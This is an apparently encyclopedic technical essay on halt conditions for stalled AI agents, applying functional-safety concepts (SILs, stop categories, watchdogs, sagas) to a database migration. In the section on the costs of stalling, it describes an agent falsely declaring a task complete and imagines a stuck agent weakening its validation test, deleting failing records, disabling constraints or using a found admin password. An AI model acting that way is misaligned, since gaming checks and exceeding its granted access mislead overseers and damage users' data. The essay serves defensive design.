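# Stopping rules and halt conditions for autonomous AI agents that stop making progress

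## What it means for an agent to stop making progress

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a shell or a database connection, reads the result and chooses again. It may do this for hours with nobody watching, and it can keep acting after it has stopped making progress. A stopping rule, or halt condition, ends the run when a specified condition is met. The engineer who writes one has to decide how to detect a lack of progress, when another attempt is no longer worthwhile, and in what state the agent must leave the databases, files and accounts it was working on.

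Engineers of industrial machinery have worked on a related problem for decades. Their discipline, functional safety, covers emergency stops and the automatic shutdown of chemical plants, and it has terms for what a stop has to achieve. Most of these terms also apply to agents, but some of the assumptions behind them don't, mainly because language models fail differently from valves and relays.

### The agent loop

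An agent has two parts. The model produces text. The harness is an ordinary program around the model that feeds it input, executes the actions it asks for and can end the run. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the arrangement in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, and other agents follow much the same order:

1. The harness assembles the context, which holds the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the record of the run so far.
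2. The model reads the context and either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, for instance a command that lists a directory.
3. The harness executes the call.
4. The harness appends the output to the context.
5. Something decides whether to go round again.

One pass through this loop is a step. (Usage varies: Anthropic calls a single pass a "turn", while Bolin uses that word for everything between the user's request and the final message.)

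The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a package for building agents, describes an example run in which the model is asked to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first step, the model runs the test suite and three tests fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence and doesn't call a tool. The harness treats the missing tool call as the end of the run.

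By default, both systems treat the agent as finished when the model stops calling tools, though Bolin points out that the closing message may be a follow-up question. If the developer sets no limits, Anthropic's loop runs until the model finishes. Anthropic considers this fine for well-scoped tasks but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can run long. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) report in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* that many other frameworks also use signals from the model in deciding whether to continue or stop. A harness can decide on other grounds, but then somebody has to write a test for each task, because a general-purpose harness has no built-in definition of "done" for a particular job.

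### How a run ends

Suppose an agent has to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. It can read the old database, write to the new one, and run a validation test that compares the two. The first 6,200 records are copied and pass. After that, the test fails whatever the agent does. The agent rewrites some records, runs the test, reads the failure message and tries another change, and it is still doing this hours later. The cause might be the records, the conversion or the test itself, and the agent can't tell which from the failure message. The new database now holds 6,200 validated records and an unknown number of doubtful ones.

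This run could end in any of six ways.

| Ending | What ends the run | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Goal verified | A check on the environment, independent of the model's report, passes | All 10,000 records are in the new database and pass validation |
| Goal wrongly declared reached | The model reports completion and the harness accepts the report | The agent reports success with 3,800 records outstanding |
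| Task found impossible | The agent or a check establishes that no permitted action will reach the goal | The new database cannot hold a field that the old one requires |
| Limit reached | A count of steps, time, tokens or money hits its ceiling | The harness halts the run at step 500 |
| Error | The harness, or a service it depends on, breaks | The connection to the model provider drops |
| Outside stop | A person or a separate program ends the run | An operator kills the process |

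A harness that relies on the model's report cannot distinguish the first ending from the second. Wang and colleagues show a case from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. The task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps, but the model called the function that signals completion when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. The harness then stopped, because its stop condition did not check the speed, which was already available in the environment.

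A model's report that a task is impossible is only a claim, and some models make it more readily than others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one anonymised model, Model F, as giving up, and another, Model E, as returning to the same plan after it has failed. A stopping rule that suits one of them could work badly for the other.

Limits and errors are easier to detect, since the harness produces or observes them directly. Anthropic's harness returns separate labels for runs that hit a turn limit, budget limit or retry limit, and for runs that failed during execution. Another field shows whether the model refused the request. These labels describe how the loop ended, but someone still has to check the database to see whether all the customer records are in place.

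The last two rows of the table match a distinction from older work on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a shutdown as an intentional halt by an authorised entity, and an outage as a period of incorrect or missing service after a failure. An operator who kills the migration causes a shutdown, while a crashed harness causes an outage, which stops work on the data at a moment nobody chose.

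### How a run stalls

A stall is a stretch of a run in which the agent keeps acting but gets no closer to its goal, often even though every individual step succeeds.

The simplest form of stalling is exact repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counts an agent as repeating itself when it calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns, and gives the example of an agent that typed the command "HEAD NORTH" into a session three times in a row. The threshold of three is a convention, and a harness could reasonably use another number. Another agent in the same evaluation tried to quit but could not. It wrote "I am giving up" at turn 71, then kept restating that intention instead of ending the run.

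An agent can also cycle through a sequence of actions. In the migration, it might change a column from text to number, see the test fail, change it back, see the test fail again, and then repeat both changes. A rule that checks for identical consecutive calls would miss this, because each call differs from the one before. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from the record of their runs, defines a cycle as leaving a state of the environment and later returning to exactly the same state with no progress towards the goal. An agent that has hit a dead end may need to go back before it can take a different path, so *TIDE* calls this a loop only if the agent then repeats the earlier cycle. Exact repetition and cycling together make up livelock, the kind of stall in which the agent repeats an action or a sequence of actions.

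Error codes do little to reveal that an agent has stopped making progress. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a hometown, look up its coordinates, find the nearest national park and compute a driving route. The agent fetched the Wikipedia page on Stephen King, sent a query for coordinates, received a response without any, and fetched the Stephen King page again. The two copies of the page had the same recorded length, but all three requests returned HTTP 200, the code for success, so a monitor that watched only for failed calls would not have detected a problem.

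Lack of progress is hardest to recognise when the agent keeps changing things without getting closer to the goal. The migrating agent edits the conversion rule, rewrites 300 records, adds a logging table and then writes a helper script. The environment never returns to an earlier state, so *TIDE*'s definition of a cycle does not apply. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses a broader term, "step loop", for a group of consecutive steps that repeats the same action or intent without advancing the task. Including intent means the definition covers retries that differ only in wording. It still does not cover an agent that tries a new bad idea every time, because that agent repeats neither its actions nor its intentions.

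To catch that agent, the harness needs a progress measure, which is a quantity computed from the state of the environment that changes only when the task advances. In the migration, the harness could use the number of distinct customer records that pass validation, which stays at 6,200. Counting the rows written would not work, because that number rises with every failed attempt. Even a good measure cannot always distinguish a stall from useful work that has not yet produced a result. An engineer tracking down a bug, for example, may spend an hour with nothing to show for it and then fix the problem in a minute.

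Finally, an agent may wait for something that will never happen. For example, it may keep checking whether a crashed process has released a database lock, or whether a colleague who has left the company has approved a request. Each check is correct, and the same behaviour would be sensible if the lock were about to clear.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) offers a possible, partial explanation for why an agent doesn't notice that it is stuck. In the paper's experiments, a model tries to solve the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle whose joints must be moved in the right order. A failed attempt leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model reads the same state again and gets no new signal that might lead it to try a different action. The agents eventually broke out of their loops, but they often used up their interaction budget before solving the puzzle.

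In other cases, the program around the model causes the problem. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches source code for loops that can call a model or a tool repeatedly with no effective bound. In one project, LiteRAG, the program asks the model for a plan until it can parse the answer, but it discards the parser's errors and sets no limit on attempts. In a virtual assistant from NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a line asking for "a real output" and calls the model again, so the context grows each round.

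Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of 6,549 agent projects, or about 0.7%. The largest group, 17 of the 68, consisted of retries with no limit. A harness would have this fault if it sent the migrating agent back to work after every failed validation. The percentage counts only programs whose code permits an endless loop, and Hou and colleagues deliberately left out any lack of progress that an analyst cannot infer from code. It would therefore not include an agent that used all of a 500-step allowance without achieving anything.

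### What a stall costs besides money

The obvious cost is money. Of the 68 loops, 65 could use up a budget for model calls, and 19 could fill the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

But the agent also acts on systems outside itself. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and its closing message is only a small part of the result. A stalled agent keeps producing that kind of output. If the migration tool inserts new rows instead of overwriting old ones, twenty attempts at a batch of 100 records leave 2,000 rows where there should be 100. If each new row triggers a welcome email, every customer in the batch gets twenty. Hou and colleagues list repeated side effects among the dangers of an endless loop, and give file writes, database updates and support tickets as examples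 of agent actions. However, their tally of impacts covers only consumed resources, so the case for this harm rests on how tool calls work rather than on a count of incidents.

A stalled agent can also take actions that nobody intended. Anthropic writes that when a harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and "typically attempts a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed". Anthropic gives no rate for either outcome. Users usually want the agent to try something else, and this ability is a large part of why an agent is more useful than a fixed script. But the agent runs out of sensible alternatives first. The migrating agent might then loosen the validation test, delete the records that fail it, switch off a constraint in the new database, or use an administrator's password that it found in a configuration file. The first three could produce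 a passing test, and a harness that checked only the test would record the goal as reached.

### Terms from functional safety

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise.

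Suppose the migration script cuts surnames off after 30 characters. The fault is present from the first record but stays dormant until record 6,201, the first with a longer surname. The shortened surname in the new database is the error. If the company then posts a letter addressed to that shortened surname, the misaddressed letter is the failure. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that describes the intended function badly, so the validation test could itself be faulty.

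The terms for danger come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in the late 1990s. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, finds these definitions loose. One of his complaints is that the standard limits harm to physical injury or damage to people's health, including injury that follows from damage to property or the environment. In 2007 an Airbus A340 overran the runway at Quito and was fit only for scrap, but on Ladkin's reading this was not a "hazardous event" under the standard because nobody was hurt. The loss of 3,800 customer records would not count as harm either. For agents, harm has to include damage to data, money and systems, so a half-converted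 customer table that a live service might read is a hazard.

The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and assumes risk never falls to zero. A safety function detects a dangerous condition and brings the system to a safe state, or keeps it in one. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control equipment, reproduces the standard's related term "safe failure", which covers a safety function that operates when it isn't needed. The counterpart for an agent is a false stop, which halts a run that should have continued.

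An agent is in a safe state when it and everything it has touched can be left alone for a stated time at acceptable risk. Reaching that state can take a while. The lexicon of IADC, the drilling contractors' association, reproduces an example from an ISO technical report in which a plant takes eight hours on average to shut down after its safety system develops a dangerous fault, and the fault remains dangerous until the shutdown is complete. Killing the migration process takes a second, but it leaves the state of the customer table as uncertain as before.

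Faults also differ in how they arise. A random hardware fault comes from physical degradation. Engineers cannot predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate across many parts. A systematic fault comes from specification, design or (for a language model) training, and it appears whenever its triggering conditions occur. The ISO definitions in the IADC lexicon give software bugs as the example and add that repair without modification will usually not remove the cause. Learned components do not fit neatly into this scheme. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology, which the 2010 edition lacked.

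Whether a retry can work depends on which of the two kinds of fault occurred. If a worn cable dropped the connection during record 6,201, a second attempt may well succeed. If the script shortens long surnames, the test will fail at the same record every time the agent reruns the script.

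## How functional-safety standards specify a stop

In functional safety, engineers specify a stop before anyone builds it. IEC 61508 sets out the general method, and several industries have standards derived from it or close to it, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for cars. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers doubted that they could trust them with a shutdown. Lundteigen (2026) recalls in *Functional Safety* that these engineers found relays easier to understand and check, and worried that a software fault could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered it. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to use such controllers safely.

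The standard separates the equipment that can cause harm from the control system that runs it. A safety function handles hazards that the control system fails to contain. In the customer migration, the databases are the equipment, the agent is the control system, and the safety function is whatever halts the run.

Under ISO 12100, the standard for machine risk assessment, designers first remove a hazard by design if possible, then add protective devices such as emergency stops, and use warnings and training for the risk that remains (Lundteigen, *Safety of Machinery*). For the migrating agent, a database account that cannot delete records is therefore better protection than a stop that interrupts the deletion halfway.

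### The parts of a safety function

The specification starts from a hazard and ends with a reliability figure. The table shows Lundteigen's example, a gas detection function for a hydrocarbon facility, alongside a possible version for the migration.

| Part | Gas detection | Migrating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Leaking gas that could ignite | A half-converted customer table that a live service might read |
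| Triggering condition | Gas at 30% of the lowest concentration that can explode, or less | Three counts in a row, five minutes apart, with no newly validated record |
| Detection | Gas detectors | A query that counts validated records |
| Reaction | A controller sends alarms and shutdown commands | The harness refuses further tool calls and rolls back the open batch |
| Safe state | The signals have left the controller | No open batch, no access for the agent, live service still on the old table |
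| Deadline | Under 5 seconds for the detector to respond, under 2 more to show the alarm | Before the first duplicate email goes out |
| Required reliability | Fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands | Misses fewer than 1 in 100 stalls |

The gas detection function reaches its safe state when the signals leave the controller, which looks odd because gas may still be leaking. The facility's engineers split the function in two for convenience, and a separate specification covers the fire pumps and the emergency shutdown. But protection depends on both parts, and machinery engineers also define a safety function from the sensor through to the device that acts. An agent's harness can fail at the same point, between the signal and the action. For example, it may log "run halted" while a conversion job that the agent started is still running on the database server.

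IEC 61511 lists more than two dozen items that a specification must cover, and several are easy to forget when the system is an agent. One is the reset, meaning who may restart the system after a stop and how. If the harness restarts the migration automatically, the agent goes straight back to the surname that doesn't fit. Another is the bypass. An engineer who switches off the stall check for one slow import needs a rule for switching it on again. The list also covers states that are safe individually but hazardous together. Making the old database read-only may be safe, and so may taking the new one offline, but if both happen at once the company can't record an order.

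The specification also has to limit false stops. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists activating when not needed among the typical ways a safety function fails, along with not acting and acting too early or too late. IEC 61511 requires a maximum rate of false trips for each function, where a "trip" means taking the system to its safe state. Without such a limit, a designer could eliminate missed stops by halting every run after one minute.

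Ladkin criticises IEC 61508 for assigning hazard analysis to one stage of the life cycle, although later design decisions keep introducing new hazards. In his example of a level crossing, engineers can ask at the outset what happens if a train approaches and the barrier stays up, but they can't ask about a severed cable until somebody has decided to connect the train sensors to the processor with one. The standard does call for another analysis if later decisions change the basis of the first, but Ladkin thinks this understates the problem, because software development brings new hazards at every stage. Giving an agent new tools also introduces hazards. An analysis of the migration done before the agent could send email would not have included the risk of sending twenty welcome messages to the same customer.

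Some useful protections don't fit the definition of a safety function. An airbag reduces the injuries in a collision, but the car is just as damaged, so it has not reached a safe state. Ladkin suggests treating the airbag as an "honorary safety function". A backup of the customer table is similar. It reduces the harm from a bad run, but it doesn't halt the run and can't recall an email the agent has sent.

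### The deadline

A stop can work perfectly and still come too late. The timing rule is:

*detection time + reaction time < time from the fault to the hazardous event*

Process engineers call the time on the right the process safety time, and the corresponding term in ISO 26262 is the fault-tolerant time interval. The times on the left must be worst cases. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Application Requirements*, written for users of its industrial controllers, defines system reaction time as the longest time from a safety-related event or a fault until the system is in its safe state, so it already includes detection time.

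The stall check in the table can take 20 minutes to detect a stall. If the agent stalls just after a count, the next count may still show an increase from the last good record, and three flat counts must follow. If rolling back the batch and closing the connections takes another ten minutes, the whole stop takes 30. If the company's mail system sends a welcome email 20 minutes after a new row appears, customers receive duplicates before the stop is complete, even though every part of it has worked as designed.

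The engineer could count more often or trip after two flat counts, but either change would halt more runs that were merely slow. Holding new emails for an hour is probably better, because it lengthens the time before harm occurs. Chemical engineers can seldom do this so easily, because they can't put a reaction on hold.

### How reliable the stop must be

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a safety function's level depends on how much the function has to reduce risk. For a function in low-demand mode, which has to act less than once a year on average, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand (PFD).

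| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 failure in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a dangerous condition arises once a year and the function has a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³. The function fails once in 200 demands, so the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. Lundteigen calls this factor of 200, which is 1 divided by the PFD, the risk reduction factor.

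The simplest calculation is for one channel, meaning a single chain of sensor, logic and final device with no backup. Some of its failures are dangerous and undetected, so the stop no longer works and nobody knows until there is a demand or a proof test, which is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden failures. Let λ be the rate of these failures per hour and τ the number of hours between proof tests. If λ is constant, the probability that the channel has already failed *t* hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when the number is small. This probability climbs from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, so its average is half of that:

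*PFD ≈ λ × τ / 2*

For a component with two undetected dangerous failures per million hours and a test once a year (8,760 hours), the PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 8.8 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 range. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the same failure rate and test interval and find that such a component runs for about 56 years, on average, before it fails. An installation with 25 of them, however, can expect a test to find a failure about every two years. They also point out that the PFD can be read as a share of time. Here, the stop would not work for about 77 hours a year, averaged over many such channels.

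Automatic self-tests can find some dangerous failures much sooner than a yearly proof test. The share of the dangerous failure rate that they detect is called diagnostic coverage. With 90% coverage, the rate of undetected dangerous failures falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the PFD to about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the range for SIL 3. Lundteigen gives credit for a detected failure only if it forces the system into its safe state, or if people resolve it quickly compared with the time available to deal with the hazard. A crash of the stall check that a monitor reports on Friday should therefore not count as detected if the agent keeps working all weekend and nobody reads the message until Monday.

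IEC 61508 also limits a design's SIL according to its structure, however good its PFD. Lundteigen explains that these limits are useful because optimistic failure rates can make a simple design look better than it is. The limit depends on how well engineers understand the device and on its safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either safe or detected. If a single channel's failure modes are not all known, as is usually the case for a programmable controller, and its safe failure fraction is between 90% and 99%, it can be rated SIL 2 at most. The channel with 90% coverage could therefore have a PFD in the SIL 3 range and still be allowed only SIL 2. A harness on a general-purpose computer would surely count as one of the less understood devices.

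It can be hard to decide which failures count as dangerous. *Safe vs Dangerous*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a sensor for a gas that can kill at concentrations above 10%. The sensor has a stated accuracy of plus or minus 2%, and a stuck bit makes it read 1% too low, which is still within that accuracy. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a failure is safe only if it trips the system or makes a trip more likely, and this one makes a trip less likely. The post leans towards calling the fault dangerous but notes that one could argue it has no effect. A progress counter that occasionally counts a duplicate record has the same kind of fault, since its errors always make the run look healthier than it is.

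The low-demand table covers only functions that have to act less than once a year, a condition that many agent systems will not meet. A company that runs thousands of agents may have to halt several every day. At ten stalls a day, a stop that failed once in 200 demands would miss about 18 stalls a year. For functions that have to act once a year or more, IEC 61508 instead uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 2 means a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The low-demand figures suit a rarer function, such as an emergency stop that cuts off every agent at once.

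### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a failed channel as repaired the moment a test finds the fault. Lundteigen and Rausand work through the example of a safety valve in a subsea well, where the operator may wait a month for a rig to repair it. With 8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the wait alone adds 5.8 × 10⁻³ to the PFD if the well keeps producing. The operator could avoid this by shutting in the well until the valve is repaired. Similarly, a company whose stall check is broken can suspend its agents until the check works again.

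The formula also covers only one channel, and common-cause failures limit how much extra channels help. Lundteigen and Rausand consider three sensors, any two of which can trip the system. Each has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and is tested yearly. They assume that 10% of these failures have a common cause that disables all three sensors. Common-cause failures then account for about 87% of the PFD. Three stall checks that read the same log could likewise all fail at once if the log stopped updating.

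The largest omission from the formula for probability of failure on demand (PFD) is systematic faults. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* gives the example of a fire detector installed in the wrong place. The detector may pass every test and still not respond to a real fire. Testing it twice as often would halve the calculated PFD but wouldn't help. A stall check that looks only for identical consecutive calls has the same kind of fault, because it will miss every longer cycle however often an engineer confirms that it catches identical calls.

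This is one reason the standard has levels as well as probabilities. A higher SIL brings stricter requirements for software development, tools and working procedures, which are meant to make systematic faults rare enough to neglect. That approach is reasonable for a stop made of ordinary code. It is less clear that it can work for a language model, whose faults nobody wrote into a specification and which may have no stable failure rate for the formula.

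### The three stop categories

Once a safety function trips, it still has to bring the equipment to rest. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The standard does not cover software agents, so the last column is an analogy.

| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power at once | Kill the process and revoke its access at once |
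| 1 | Make a controlled stop, then cut power | Finish or roll back the current operation, then revoke access |
| 2 | Make a controlled stop and keep power on | Pause the loop and keep access, so that the run can resume |

For an agent, the equivalent of power is access to tools. A model with no credentials can still produce text, but it can't change a database.

Category 0 is the fastest and roughest stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the robot arm may leave its programmed path. The company uses this stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. Similarly, an agent that loses access in the middle of a batch may leave only some of the records converted.

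Cutting the power also doesn't stop all movement immediately. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of its product documentation, tells operators to make sure that nothing can be harmed while a machine coasts down, and to stay clear until it stops. Similarly, after an agent's process has died, the database server may still be running the agent's last command, a scheduled job may start overnight, and the mail system will send whatever is in its queue. A category 0 stop for an agent therefore has to kill the process and cancel the agent's sessions and jobs on other systems.

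In a category 1 stop, a Universal Robots arm stays on its path until it stands still, and then loses power. On ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the motors brake the machine and the controller removes power after about one second, according to the manual section *Protective stop and emergency stop*. An agent's clean-up needs a similar time limit, since without one it can stall too. Ordinary code in the harness should do the clean-up, because the model has just failed to make progress. The safe state depends on the work, and for a half-finished migration it has to be specifically designed.

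A category 2 stop leaves the machine ready to move. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the German sensor maker wenglor, says that it may be used only to change operating mode, not to shut a machine down in the event of danger. A paused agent is also ready to act, since it still has its credentials and a single command restarts it. Pausing is convenient while a manager decides whether to approve the next batch, but it is a poor response to an agent that has begun to delete the records that fail validation.

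A risk assessment determines which category a machine needs, as Schneider Electric notes, and one system may need more than one category. In the migration, an ordinary stall calls for category 1, because a few more seconds of controlled work do little harm and leave the table in a known condition. If the agent starts using the administrator's password it found in a configuration file, category 0 is better, because whatever the agent might do next is a bigger problem than a half-written batch.

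### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is one of the oldest ways to detect that a computer has stopped working properly. The timer runs on a separate clock from the computer's, and the program must keep resetting it. If the program crashes or hangs, the resets stop, the timer runs out and the system goes to its safe state.

Part 7 of IEC 61508, a catalogue of techniques, describes several versions of the watchdog timer, in increasing strictness. The simplest sets only a maximum interval between resets. For an agent, the harness could reset the timer after every step. This would catch a tool call that never returns or a hung connection to the model provider, but not an agent that keeps rewriting the same 300 records.

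A windowed watchdog sets a minimum as well as a maximum time between resets, so it also trips if resets come too quickly. This catches a program that skips part of its work. It would also catch an agent that resends the same malformed query hundreds of times a minute, getting an error each time. But an agent's steps vary greatly in length. A directory listing may take a second and a test suite an hour, and a window wide enough for both will miss most stalls.

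The next version checks that the program passes its checkpoints in the right order. IEC also describes a combination in which the program can reset the timer only if the order was correct. This is a strong test for a conventional controller, because one that reads its sensors, computes an output and sets its valves in the right order and on time is probably doing its job. In the migration, the correct order might be to read a batch, convert it, write it and validate it. The stalled agent repeats these steps in order and resets the timer on schedule, even though the validation fails each time.

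The design of these watchdogs is based on the assumption that a program that runs correctly is also making progress. That holds for a controller with a fixed routine, but an agent typically stalls while each of its steps succeeds, so the reset has to depend on progress. In the migration, the harness would reset the timer only when the count of validated records exceeds its previous highest value. If any increase were enough, an agent that deleted 50 good records and converted them again would reset the timer without making progress. Once the count stopped rising at 6,200, the resets would stop and the timer would run out, however busy the agent was.

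IEC stresses that the watchdog timer's reset points must be in the right place in the program. For an agent, they belong outside anything the model controls. If the agent can reset the timer with a tool call, or by writing "progress: 62%" in a status file, it may keep doing so by mistake while it is stuck. Choosing the timeout is harder. It has to exceed the longest stretch of useful work that produces no countable result, which is perhaps a few minutes for a batch of records but may be an hour or more for an agent looking for a bug. For such work, even a well-placed watchdog will detect a stall late or halt some runs that were about to succeed.

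The watchdog can fail too. Plant engineers often arrange for a loss of power to cause the trip. In one of Lundteigen's sample requirements, a controller that loses power releases the shutdown valves to their safe position. Similarly, if an agent's database credentials expire after ten minutes unless the watchdog renews them, the agent loses access soon after the watchdog crashes. IEC also describes a start-up check that lets the system start only if the timing monitor works. Before each migration, the harness could run a dummy agent that converts nothing, and start the real one only if the watchdog halts the dummy on time.

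## Safe states for an agent with unfinished work

Halting the customer migration stops the agent from choosing new actions, but the effects of its earlier ones continue in databases, schedulers and mailboxes.

### What outlasts the process

The table lists what a halted migration could leave behind and where a program could look for it.

| Left behind | What it can still do | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
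| Half-finished changes | Give a live service a customer with no postcode | A validation query on every table the run wrote to |
| Locks | Keep other programs out of the customer table | The database's list of sessions and locks |
| Credentials | Let any program that holds a copy log in | The login system's list of active credentials |
| Scheduled jobs | Start another import at 2 a.m. | The scheduler |
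| Subprocesses | Go on converting records | The process list on each machine |
| Delegated agents | Continue with their share of the task | A register of runs |
| Messages | Send a customer to an account that doesn't work yet | The mail queue, until the message has gone |

A halted agent can leave behind running processes and locks that are easy to miss. On Linux, killing a process does not by default kill the processes it started, so a conversion script can go on writing records after its parent is killed. A database normally releases a lock when the connection that holds it closes, but if the agent's machine loses its network, the server may keep the connection open and the lock in place until a timeout. If the agent wrote "migration running" into a settings table to keep other programs away, the entry stays until somebody deletes it.

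Delegated agents are probably the hardest to find. Suppose the migrating agent asked a second agent to clean up postal addresses. The second agent runs in its own loop with its own database login, and it may have started a third. A harness can keep track of them if it records every process, job, agent and credential in a register, under the same run number, before starting or issuing it. If it recorded them afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave something running that isn't in the register. Without a register, an engineer has to work from the agent's transcript, which won't show what a script started on its own.

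### A definition that a program can check

An agent's safe state includes everything it has touched and has to last for a stated time. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report on a seminar of safety researchers and engineers, who regarded safety as a property of a whole system, which a machine-learning component cannot have by itself. A test for a safe state therefore has to query the systems around the agent. For the migration, it could require five conditions:

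1. Nothing that the run started can still make changes, including open database sessions, queued messages and delegated agents.
2. No credential that the agent used, or could have read, still works.
3. Every system that the run changed passes a consistency check, and the people and programs that depend on it can go on using it.
4. A record accounts for every action that changed something and marks those whose outcome is unknown.
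5. The first four conditions will stay true without anyone's help for longer than it could take somebody to respond.

The fifth condition needs a number, which we can call the holding time:

*holding time > longest time until somebody responds*

Suppose the harness halts the migration at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The state is safe at first because the live service still uses the old database. However, the old database keeps a log of changes for the migration to read, and with the migration halted, this log will fill the disk in about 40 hours. A scheduled job will also switch the service to the new database at midnight on Sunday, 54 hours after the halt. The holding time is the shorter of the two, about 40 hours, but the first engineer arrives after 63 hours, at 9 a.m. on Monday. The state therefore becomes unsafe on Sunday morning without anything failing before then. The harness could cancel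 the switch and turn off the log, or the company could have someone on call.

A check that can't run should count as a failed check. If the mail system doesn't respond, the harness can't check whether welcome emails are queued, so it should report the state as unsafe.

### Ways of reaching a safe state

Most of the preparation for a safe halt has to happen before the agent stalls. A checkpoint is a saved state that a run can return to, and an agent needs two from the same step, one for its context and one for the environment. If the harness restores the context from step 300 but leaves the database at step 480, the agent may insert records that are already there. If it restores only the database, the agent may skip records that are no longer there, because its context lists them as done.

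An atomic transaction is a group of database changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the harness writes and validates each batch of 100 records inside one transaction, and the process terminates after 60, the new database automatically rolls back those 60 and never shows a partial batch.

Putting all 10,000 records in one transaction can hold up other work on the database. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains that a long transaction holds on to database resources, so the shorter transactions that make up most of the traffic have to wait. An agent makes the problem worse because it may spend minutes on model calls between two writes.

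Their alternative, the saga, splits the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, and other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did. Suppose that moving one customer takes three transactions:

- T₁ inserts the customer in the new database, and its compensation C₁ deletes the row.
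- T₂ opens an account with the billing provider, and C₂ closes it.
- T₃ moves the customer's stored documents.

If T₃ fails, its own changes disappear because it is atomic, and the system runs C₂ and then C₁. The full history is T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁.

This is weaker than a rollback. Other programs can see the new row as soon as T₁ commits, and they may act on it before C₁ deletes it. If the customer has paid an invoice through the new billing account, closing the account could lose the payment. A compensation therefore has to check what has happened since T₁ committed. It can also fail halfway, so it must be safe to run twice. An engineer should write and test it before the agent starts.

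Compensation also depends on knowing which actions took effect. If the process crashes after asking the billing provider to open an account but before the reply arrives, the account may or may not exist. A harness can log the request before sending it, with a unique ID that it also sends to the provider. After a crash, it can look up that ID with the provider to find out whether the account exists, if the provider supports such queries.

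Sometimes it's simpler to finish the work. If the agent reaches its spending limit with 95 of 100 records written, finishing the batch takes seconds and avoids leaving it partly written. This makes sense only if the remaining work has a time limit and there is no reason to think it will fail.

The harness must revoke the agent's access in every case. If the clean-up uses the agent's own database login, the harness has to leave that login active during the clean-up or lose the ability to roll back. A separate login with permission only for the clean-up lets the harness revoke the agent's login first and still roll back. The harness must also close any open sessions, because some systems check a credential only at login, so a session can continue after the credential is revoked.

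The last step is to hand the work over to a person. The handover record should give the last state that passed validation, every change since then, any actions with unknown outcomes, the clean-up the harness has done, and when the current state will stop being safe. The harness can take all of this from its own log. The model's explanation of what went wrong may help the engineer, but it should go in a separate field marked as the model's account.

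### Actions that nothing can undo

None of these methods can recall an email that a customer has read, retrieve a file that a stranger has downloaded, restore a deleted table that had no backup or recover a payment from someone who refuses to return it. A second email can apologise for the first but cannot undo it. Stopping the agent after such an action is too late, so the control has to come before the action.

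An engineer can often make the action reversible. The agent can rename an old table instead of deleting it, and a scheduled job can delete it 30 days later. Outgoing mail can wait in a queue. These measures need no one's attention, so they are worth trying first.

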